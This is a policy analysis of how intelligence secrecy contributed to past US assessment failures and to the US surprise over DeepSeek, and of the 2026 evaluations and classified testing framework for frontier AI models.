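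That dissent was in the estimate, where the senior officials who received it could read it. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available to the agencies indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) had already argued that the agencies' way of reaching agreement let weak evidence outweigh strong evidence. Compartments therefore explain little of the mistake. Cleared specialists inside the government were right about the tubes, but their view did not prevail. Clearing more AI experts may likewise not be enough, because an expert's objection helps only if the people writing the assessment have to answer it.

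Secrecy did more to mislead the public. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the tubes were suited only to nuclear weapons programs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), citing the New York Times, pointed out that she knew the government's foremost nuclear experts had concluded otherwise. Because the estimate was secret, voters could not compare her statement with the dissent it contained.

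Secrecy also contributed to U.S. intelligence agencies' errors about Iraq's biological weapons. Their belief that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories depended almost entirely on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. The foreign intelligence service that controlled access to him would not let the Americans question him directly, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Direct questioning might have exposed him, so the foreign service's protection of its source may well have kept the agencies from discovering the fabrication.

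The inquiry, however, mostly blamed the Defense Intelligence Agency for failing to vet Curveball and intelligence leaders for not warning policymakers about growing doubts before the war. Cirincione (2005) drew attention to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. The inquiry found no political pressure on analysts, but it did find, as the Arms Control Association noted, that they worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom." People in such an environment can fail to use information even when they have all of it.

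### COVID-19, 2020

The intelligence agencies' first warning about COVID-19 came from public information. On December 31, 2019, an analyst at the National Center for Medical Intelligence, a small unit within the Defense Department, noticed an alert on ProMED, an email network that reports disease outbreaks. The unit published a warning of a possible pandemic the same day. The Federation of American Scientists, not an intelligence agency, created ProMED in 1993 and ran it on a small budget, according to the federation's *COVID-19 Highlights Need for Public Intelligence* (2020).

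Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee (2022) reviewed how the agencies performed in the following weeks and found that reporting throughout January relied on public sources, diplomatic cables and the agencies' own experts. The first valuable secret report on the virus went out only in late January, according to CNN's *US intel agencies likely missed chances to investigate Covid pandemic's origin* (2022). The medical unit did well with the information it had, judging on January 24 that the virus had a roughly even chance of becoming a global pandemic within four months. The World Health Organization declared one less than seven weeks later.

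The agencies did not issue a general order to collect more information on the virus until January 29, so most spies and satellites had not been looking for it before then. The episode is therefore weak evidence that open sources are better than secret ones. The House Intelligence Committee criticized the agencies for spying too little. Staff of the medical unit said the lack of secret reporting had frustrated them, and the committee thought secret collection could have revealed what the Chinese government was concealing. The committee blamed the delay on a culture that rewards work on foreign armies and leaders' intentions and neglects "soft" threats such as disease.

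Secrecy may still have made public information harder to use. Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, reports that officers on classified networks often cannot easily reach the ordinary internet. The agencies had also closed their portal for open-source material in 2019. However, the review did not identify any fact about the virus that these obstacles kept out of an assessment.

The evidence is also incomplete, because the committee never saw the president's daily intelligence briefings and had to rely on drafts and interviews. Margolin and Meek (2020), in *Intelligence report warned of coronavirus crisis as early as November*, cited four unnamed sources who described a secret November 2019 report based on intercepts and satellite images. The earliest activity the committee could find was the analyst's ProMED entry on December 31. If the November report existed, secrecy or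 neglect kept a very important warning from having any effect, but nothing else in the review supports the claim that it existed.

The Democrats' review was also part of a political fight. They argued that the agencies' warnings were clear by late January and that President Trump played them down in public. The day before the review came out, Republicans on the same committee had accused the agencies of downplaying a possible link between the virus and a Chinese weapons program. They cited classification and gave no details, so readers could not judge the accusation, and CNN could not verify it.

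### The warning about Ukraine, 2022

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration published intelligence findings, later proved correct, that President Vladimir Putin intended to invade. Merchant calls this a high-profile success for agencies with unique powers to penetrate communications and recruit agents. Much less is public about how the agencies reached these findings than about any of the four failures.

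Secrets matter most for questions like whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Commercial satellite photographs can show tanks gathering near a border, but they look much the same whether a leader plans to attack or only to threaten. Without secret information, analysts would have had to guess Russia's intentions. Public sources were more useful for following the war itself. Lawmakers and intelligence officials widely read the Institute for the Study of War's daily analyses of Russian and Ukrainian tactics, which were based on satellite images, online posts and other open material.

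By publishing the finding, the administration risked showing Moscow what US agencies could see. Jennifer Sims's rule that an advantage disappears once someone gives it away does not quite fit this case, because the advantage came partly from other governments knowing. Publication also let the public check the forecast, which would have embarrassed the agencies if Russia had not invaded.

The administration could release the finding without revealing how it had been obtained. The 9/11 Commission had similarly recommended that agencies separate information from its sources when they first write a report, so that as many people as possible within the government can read the information and anyone who needs the rest can ask for it.

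The warning concerned only Putin's intentions, and knowing his plans could not establish how well his army would fight.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | Important fact | Did secrecy keep it out? | Would it have changed the assessment? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Calcium shipments implied large uranium output | No, the analysts had it | Probably | Trust in old geological surveys |
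| September 11, 2001 | Suspected terrorists had US visas | Yes | Very probably | Poor sharing and weak management |
| Iraq's tubes, 2002 | The tubes matched Iraq's rockets | Possibly, for the Army's analysts | Probably | Refusal to test an assumption |
| COVID-19, 2020 | The outbreak was spreading in China | No, early reports were public | Analysts did use it | Late collection and low priority |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Putin intended to invade | No | Analysts did use it | A success |

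The table simplifies the causes, and some entries are matters of judgment. If the Iraq row covered biological weapons, Curveball would add a partial "yes" to it. Soviet spying would add a "possibly" to the first row.

These cases provide little evidence about whether vetting keeps out experts. In 1949 and 2002 the relevant specialists already worked for the government, and in 2001 CIA and FBI staff had the missing facts. But inquiries mainly examine people who were inside the government. If a rejected applicant could have corrected a mistake, investigators would have no file on her and no reason to interview her. The reformers' explanation could therefore be true even if such reports contain almost no evidence of it.

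### Why failures are a misleading sample

Governments investigate disasters far more often than successes, so secrecy's role is easier to see in failures than in ordinary work. Suppose agencies make 1,000 assessments and hold back relevant information in 300 of them. Twenty assessments go badly wrong, and investigators find that officials had held back information in six of those. Six in twenty is 30 percent, the same as the rate for all 1,000, so the finding would not show that secrecy made failure more likely, even though it would sound damning. To blame secrecy, investigators would also have to count how often agencies held back information when their assessments were right, and they rarely do.

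The WMD Commission called 20/20 hindsight an occupational hazard of inquiries like its own. Once investigators know which fact mattered, they can trace it through the files and find everyone who failed to pass it on. The CIA analyst in New York knew thousands of things that his FBI colleagues did not, but almost none of them would have been useful to the FBI.

The public record can also make secrecy look better or worse than it is. If a secret source prevents a surprise, officials may say nothing in order to protect the source. If analysts working in secret make a mistake that never causes a visible disaster, it may go unnoticed. The first omission makes secrecy look worse and the second makes it look better, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

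The best available comparison is between the last weeks of 1999 and the summer of 2001. In late 1999, the same agencies that later missed the September 11 plot worked well together. Jordan had arrested 16 al Qaeda members planning bombings, and a US customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border for an attack on Los Angeles airport. The arrests were on the evening news. The FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing about terrorism, shared a great deal, and its field offices received a large number of calls from worried citizens. In the summer of 2001, most of the warnings were secret, and little news coverage alerted anyone to the threat.

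The 9/11 Commission thought that shared information was at least as important to the 1999 success as general anxiety about computer failures at the turn of the millennium. That is plausible, but comparing 1999 with 2001 gives only weak evidence for it because the threat, the public mood and luck also differed. The agencies also had a captured bomber to discuss in 1999, while in 2001 they had only warnings without a date, place or method.

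### Commercial AI is harder to hide

The Soviet Union could silence its physicists and hide its bomb factories deep inside the country. An AI company that wants customers has to let them use its models, and some companies also publish their research and let anyone download their models. Government analysts can test these models directly, which they could never do with a Soviet reactor. Thousands of outside programmers may also notice a surprising ability in ordinary use and write about it publicly.

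In 2002, most US intelligence agencies misjudged the aluminum tubes even though they had samples from a seized shipment and could measure and spin them in a laboratory. The WMD Commission called the dispute largely technical and said the critical facts were "known or knowable." An agency that downloads a foreign AI model could make a similar mistake, for example by running only the tests that fit what it already believes about the developer.

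AI companies do have secrets, including unreleased models, the data and computing power used for training, and the methods their competitors would most like to copy. These are closer to the problem of 1949, and public tests reveal little about them. But they can get out through engineers who change jobs, suppliers who know what a company buys, and investors who ask questions. A government that uses AI hides its intentions in a more familiar way, and the Ukraine case suggests that spies and intercepts can be very good at uncovering them.

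A mistake about AI may also take much longer to discover. American instruments detected radioactive traces from the first Soviet bomb, and within weeks it was clear that the forecast had been wrong. A wrong view of what an AI model can do could last for years without causing a shock large enough to prompt an inquiry.

The mistake from 1949 most likely to be repeated is using American experience to predict how fast a rival will progress. A follower knows that a method works before spending money on it, can read what the leader has published, and may find a cheaper way to the same result. Analysts who judged a Chinese developer mainly by how much its American rivals had spent would be repeating the CIA's assumption about Soviet uranium. The surprise over DeepSeek is a chance to check whether any analysts did this.

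## What the United States missed about Chinese AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model, and anyone could download it. Senior US officials said they were surprised, and on January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

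DeepSeek had been publishing its methods for a year before its progress surprised American officials. They could have anticipated it without secret information, so clearances and classification probably explain little of the surprise. More likely, few people who could understand the company's papers had the job of reading them. The intelligence agencies' files on DeepSeek are still secret, though, and could change this conclusion.

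### What was public beforehand

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund used AI to make trading decisions. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* dates the start of Liang's large purchases of Nvidia chips to 2021. Chinese news outlets published admiring profiles of the company in its first year. The profiles described its ambition to build human-level AI and even the size of its new office, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief.

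The technical evidence was stronger. DeepSeek posted five research papers between January 2024 and January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) lists them with their abstracts. Specialists outside China were also following the company. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote about it several times, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, profiled it two months before the market fell.

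| Date | What became public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese press profiles of the company | The Cipher Brief |
| January 2024 | First paper, on a model that beat Meta's Llama 2 in DeepSeek's tests | Zegart and Johnston |
| May 2024 | V2 paper, on a model that was much cheaper to train and run | Zegart and Johnston |
| June 2024 | Coder-V2 paper, reporting better coding and math scores than GPT-4 Turbo | Zegart and Johnston |
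| July 2024 | Long Chinese-language interview with Liang | Mok |
| November 27, 2024 | Profile calling DeepSeek the "quiet giant" of Chinese AI | ChinaTalk |
| December 2024 | V3 paper, including the chips and hours used in training | Zegart and Johnston |
| January 2025 | R1 paper and model | Zegart and Johnston |

The V2 paper already contained the two main ideas that made DeepSeek's later models cheap. The first was to use only part of the model at a time. V2 had 236 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but used only 21 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. The second was to compress the model's working memory of the text it has already read, which V2 did by 93 percent. V2 outperformed DeepSeek's first model and cost 42.5 percent less to train. V3 used both ideas in a larger model. Chinese competitors noticed V2 at once, and it set off a price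 war with companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

The training cost that alarmed investors had also been public for about a month before they reacted. In the V3 paper, DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 Nvidia chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with American companies' spending on entire data centers. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the true computing costs were nearly half a billion dollars.

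Part of the saving in DeepSeek V3's training cost was predictable from the industry trend. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, told a House science subcommittee in April 2025 that V3 roughly equaled American models from about eight months earlier. In his written testimony, Fist (2025) estimated that V3 had cost about a tenth as much to train as those models, but added that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year across the industry. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of about 2.5 in eight months. DeepSeek did about four times better than the trend, which is impressive but much less startling than a tenfold drop.

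### What officials knew

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it told senior officials at the Energy Department and on the National Security Council to expect competition soon. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI later recalled that the company said it believed it was four to six months ahead, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek caught up about five months later.

OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right. Mulligan said her company hadn't expected the first laboratory to match it to be Chinese. An official who accepted the estimate and assumed that the competition was American would have been correct about the timing but would not have anticipated a Chinese competitor.

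Some people in the government had noticed DeepSeek earlier. The Cipher Brief cites reports that Pentagon employees were using its chatbot by the fall of 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that AI specialists working closely with the Pentagon warned at a government-organized symposium in February 2024 that China had caught up and was ahead in some areas. That warning was too broad to give officials much reason to look at any particular company.

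Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed it for a couple of years. She didn't explain how she knew what the CIA had expected. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, said that people from American AI companies at a meeting she attended had not been surprised either. This seems to contradict Mulligan's account, but both could be true, since an engineer could know DeepSeek's work well and still not expect it to match OpenAI's newest model within five months.

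Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking in late January whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Warner receives classified briefings, so his question suggests that the intelligence agencies had not given him a firm answer. This is weak evidence, though, because he can't share classified information with reporters.

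Nobody outside the government can tell whether an intelligence analyst wrote about DeepSeek before January 2025. If nobody did, the agencies were not paying enough attention. If someone did but the report never reached senior officials, restrictions on distributing it might be to blame. If senior officials read the report and ignored it, the problem was their judgment. The public statements of surprise are consistent with all three explanations.

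### Huawei's phone chip

Fist compared the DeepSeek episode with an earlier surprise. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a smartphone with a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. US export controls were meant to keep China from making chips this advanced. Fist said the phone had revealed a gap in American understanding of what Chinese factories could make.

Fist used the term more loosely than this analysis does. SMIC's engineers knew what they were making, and an American agency might have found out through spies, intercepts or the companies that sold SMIC its equipment. But Fist did not argue that anyone in the United States knew and that secrecy kept the information from the people who needed it. Without evidence of that, the Huawei case is an intelligence gap whose cause is unknown.

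The two surprises also call for different remedies. DeepSeek published its methods online in English, so the government mainly needed people to read them. A chip factory publishes little about its production, and outsiders could examine the phone's chip only once the phone was on sale. Even then, taking a phone apart shows that SMIC can make such a chip but not how many it can make.

The number of usable AI chips China can make depends on the yield, the share of chips that work, and public estimates of it have differed widely. In early 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited unnamed industry sources who put SMIC's yield on advanced chips at about 20 percent, while the Financial Times had reported 40 percent for Huawei's AI chips, according to Fortune (2025). That difference alone could make an estimate of how much AI China can run wrong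 by a factor of two.

### Was secrecy the cause?

DeepSeek's papers clearly meet the first condition for a blind spot, since the important facts were public. They probably also meet the third, because an analyst who understood the V2 paper would have had good reason to write that DeepSeek could soon compete with American companies while using far fewer chips. It is doubtful that they meet the second condition, that a secrecy rule or habit kept the facts out.

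Investors' slow reaction to DeepSeek is the best evidence that secrecy did not cause the United States to miss its progress. Investors needed no clearances, could read anything DeepSeek published, and had billions of dollars at stake, yet the market did not fall until a month after the V3 paper came out. Many of them seem to have made the CIA's 1949 mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb, assuming that a rival would need resources on the American scale. Their failure shows that people can miss public facts about AI even without secrecy rules, but it doesn't prove that the agencies missed them for the same reason. No public record shows how government analysts estimated DeepSeek's progress.

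The clearance rules look like a minor cause of the miss. Stanford's professors could have told the government about DeepSeek without seeing any secrets. The rules may have mattered indirectly by leaving agencies without anyone who could see why the V2 paper was important. Fist thought the real problem was a lack of technical skill in government. He noted that the people building the most capable models are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government. The median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45. But clearances are only one reason such people work elsewhere, as the evidence on hiring shows.

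Neglect of open sources fits the facts better. DeepSeek's papers were free, and The Cipher Brief points to local subsidies as another public clue. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year toward computing costs, the largest program of its kind in China. An analyst following such subsidies would have had a reason to look at local companies. If analysts did not read these sources, the cause could have been a habit of secrecy that led them to undervalue public information, as Ellsberg's account would suggest, or it could have been that nobody had assigned them the subject.

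Analysts also face limits on calling American companies. According to the Cipher Brief essay, agencies treat direct contact with people in US industry as collecting foreign intelligence, which requires rigorous review. Such rules mainly restrict what spy agencies do inside the United States, so they are not secrecy rules in the usual sense. Relaxing them would have helped only if analysts had called the right people. OpenAI's leaders would have repeated the estimate officials already had, but an engineer who followed Chinese research might have mentioned DeepSeek.

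The agencies probably missed China's progress in AI mainly because it was a low priority. According to the essay, they still devoted most of their collection and analysis to traditional threats rather than economic competition. Before 2025, a hedge fund's side project that made chatbots would not have looked like a national security problem. The House committee that reviewed the early COVID-19 response had found that "soft" threats such as disease were similarly neglected.

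The available evidence therefore does not establish that secrecy caused a blind spot. Later evidence could show that it did, for example if an analyst dismissed DeepSeek's V2 paper because it was public, or if a secret report on the company never left its compartment.

### What outsiders can learn about Chinese AI

Zegart and Johnston's study of DeepSeek's staff shows how much a small team can learn without secret information. They collected the 223 names on all five papers and found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications. They then used computer scripts to reconstruct where 201 of the researchers had worked or studied.

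Of the 201 researchers, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine had spent time at US institutions, most of them for one year. They were spread over 65 institutions in 26 states, so no one at a single university could have seen the pattern. The researchers were also more experienced than news reports suggested. Their median h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, was 7, compared with 6 for the people behind OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can train excellent AI researchers largely on its own.

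The study's weak point is name matching, because many Chinese researchers share the same name in Latin letters. The catalog links DeepSeek's authors to a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company's American arm, and four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China. Some of these records probably belong to other people. Such errors would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the share who never left China may be higher than the study found. But they would also credit authors with other people's papers and citations, which makes the finding about experience less secure.

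An intelligence agency could have done most of this work in the summer of 2024, after the first three papers. It would have learned who was on the team and where they had trained, though not how good their next model would be.

Fist noted that when the U.S. government first reacted to DeepSeek in early 2025, it relied on the company's own account of its models because it had no independent analysis. CAISI has since begun to provide that analysis. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported the first such test of the company's models, and several more followed.

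CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model, shows how the method works. CAISI chose nine benchmarks in advance, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran V4 and several American models on them and then treated the models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

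p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Fitting the formula to all the results gives every model a score on the same scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

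CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure on one of the benchmarks the company had reported. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90 percent against 96 on a set of hard science questions. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI had built, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

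This supports part of the case for secrecy, because developers can't train on a test they haven't seen. But CAISI kept only the tasks private. It published the scores, the method and a description of the test, and didn't need to classify any of them.

CAISI also began to report quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI found the model's overall capability similar to that of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025.

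UK AISI and CAISI took only a week to report on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, models had to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control of the target using an average of 20 of the flaws, and K3 using none. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from the first foothold to complete success, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

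Its overall hacking score relied on the first test alone, so it is less certain than the scores for other models. The simulated network also had no defenders. Even so, officials had a usable independent estimate within a week, whereas they had none when R1 came out.

Outsiders can also study China's AI data centers. In June 2025, Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published the addresses, computing capacity and main backers of 207 of them, according to The Washington Times.

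Outsiders can estimate a site's computing capacity because a data center needs a lot of electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide. For example, if satellite images and local records suggest that a site can draw 100 megawatts, and a fifth of that goes to cooling and other overhead, 80 megawatts remain for computing. If each chip and its share of the server need 1.6 kilowatts, the site can run about 50,000 chips. Multiplying that number by the chip's published speed gives the total capacity. A mistake about the type of chip could make the estimate badly wrong, and satellite images can't show whether the racks inside are full.

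### What only secret sources could reveal

These methods rely on what a company has published, sold or built in the open, and they reveal much less about its unreleased models. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China's economy and security, said in May 2025 that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain," according to The Washington Times (2025). A test of a downloadable model therefore shows only the minimum its developer can do. If a Chinese laboratory waits six months before releasing its best model, it could be only two months behind when published estimates put the gap at eight, unless American companies are also holding back their best models.

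Chip smuggling is even harder to study from public documents, because a company that trained a model on banned chips would have good reason to leave them out of its paper. Estimates of how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek had came largely from unnamed sources. Congress's select committee on China wrote to Nvidia in April 2025 about DeepSeek's possible use of its chips and wanted incentives for industry insiders to report export violations, according to Mondaq. Shipping records can reveal some of the trade, but an intercepted message between a seller and a buyer could show where the chips went.

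The Chinese government publishes many of its industrial plans, such as its 2017 national AI development plan, but it doesn't publish how its army plans to use a particular model or what it has privately asked a company to do. These are secrets in Gregory Sims's sense, like Putin's intentions before the invasion of Ukraine. With a good intercept, analysts might learn in a day what they couldn't learn from years of reading Chinese papers.

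Secret and public evidence are most useful together. A secret count of a laboratory's chips is of little use to analysts unless they know how efficiently the laboratory trains its models. Much of that information about DeepSeek was in public papers.

### New orders in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump told the intelligence agencies to give foreign AI more attention. Section 4(e) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI that threatens national security, economic security or American competitiveness. The requirement covers everything from chips and data centers to models, and how foreign governments use and regulate AI. The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies.

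The order's inclusion of economic competitiveness matters most, because it makes a commercial company like DeepSeek a proper subject for intelligence work even if it has no known military role. The president still had to order this 17 months after R1's release, which suggests that low priority had been a problem, although orders sometimes confirm what agencies are already doing.

The order does little about the other causes. It sets no deadline for the work, although many of the memorandum's other tasks are due in 90 or 120 days. It doesn't specify how the agencies should divide their effort between public and secret sources, and it doesn't relax the limits on contacting American companies. A separate provision calls for partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology, which might create a useful channel.

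In October Trump also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The memorandum's partnerships with AI companies are meant partly to protect American models from malicious distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers.

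It is unclear how much of China's progress came from distillation. Zegart pointed out on the Hoover Institution podcast that DeepSeek had not revealed its training data, so outsiders could not tell whether it included American models' answers. Much of the evidence would be in American companies' records of who used their models, which outsiders can't inspect. Independent tests provide only indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing attacks, possibly because a developer can copy only the skills that American models show ordinary users.

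If US officials overestimate how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation, they could be surprised again. They might expect that progress to stall once American companies block the copying, and pay too little attention to original work like DeepSeek's V2. Zegart and Johnston's evidence that China has a large domestic supply of researchers is a reason to doubt that it would stall.

Published evaluations would help settle this by showing whether the gap widened after companies cut off access, but it is uncertain whether they will continue. Officials ordered a pause on CAISI's public reports in June, yet the center still published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked the Commerce Secretary why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). By November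 the center, which had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its mandate still includes assessing adversaries' AI systems, but if it does so only in private, the public will again depend largely on what Chinese developers report about their own models.

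## Classified testing of American AI models

President Trump ordered a testing process for American models in June 2026. Officials have classified its tests and threshold, and the White House has refused to release the seven-page framework for companies that take part. CAISI was much more open when it tested DeepSeek's V4, keeping some tasks private but publishing the scores and the method.

No public evidence shows that this secrecy has led to a wrong judgment about a model. But the order's text and two other government testing programs help show which mistakes could go unnoticed. Publishing everything would still leave a large gap, because companies can use a powerful model internally without ever submitting it.

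### What the order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its testing provisions gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, set the threshold for what counts as a covered frontier model, and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The provisions cover only models' cyber capabilities, not other dangers such as help with biological weapons.

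Under the White House order, a developer can ask during development whether a model counts. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," outside organizations that get a model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government jointly choose these partners. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so they may withhold them.

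The order's wording is loose in places. It applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process but not separately to the threshold, although Axios reported that the threshold is secret too. The decision reserved for the NSA director, "such a determination," could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the government's head start over the public could be much longer.

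*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, who points out that the order also sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's say over which partners get it afterward. A company could therefore wait much longer than 30 days without anyone violating the order.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

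The order rules out any mandatory license for new models, so developers can choose not to submit them. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers can't refuse the label, because the NSA assigns it using a benchmark they cannot see or contest. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Companies have other reasons to cooperate. Ten days after the order, the administration issued a directive restricting Anthropic's newest models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by RUSI, a British defense think tank. The directive used export controls, which the administration later lifted. The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, PYMNTS reported. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based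 system" for approving models. A company that saw this might hesitate to refuse a voluntary test.

### A framework that few people have seen

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that the companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House agreed. Officials later met with the three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others.

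Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly left out of these conversations. More than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Five Democratic senators had already called for a public framework and asked the administration to explain, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

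Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group sued on September 1 because it thought the executive branch was deciding, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts, which companies could release products.

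The first records arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The pages revealed little beyond the names of two senior officials involved in the discussions.

The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide:

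| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft order discussing legal authority, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

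The national security claim for the framework is hard to reconcile with an official's August remark to Axios, which implied that the document was unclassified. The exemption the government later claimed applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the document between the remark and the claim. The 2009 secrecy order allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part. The August remark may also have been careless. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of November 6.

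The earliest of the 28 messages listed in the index dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework was ready. The government describes the messages as naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. If officials used "covered model" in the order's sense, they had applied the label to at least one model before they finished writing the rules.

### What the government has reason to hide

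The best argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model on hacking tasks they have seen. This may be why V4 did so much worse relative to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private test than on public ones.

A hacking test can also reveal its creators' methods. Suppose the NSA knows of an unrepaired flaw in a foreign network's equipment and tests whether a model can find it. Publishing that task would show the foreign government what to repair. This concern is realistic. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that the NSA is already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

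The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous a sturdier basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order provided. That order relied mainly on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to count but only loosely related to what a model can do.

These arguments justify hiding much less than the government has hidden:

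| Part of the process | Would publishing it help someone cheat or attack? |
|---|---|
| The hacking tasks | Yes |
| The exact score that triggers a review | Somewhat, since a developer could aim just below it |
| The number of attempts and the tools each model gets | Little |
| The kinds of ability that count | Little |
| A model's overall result | Little, if it omits details of any attack |
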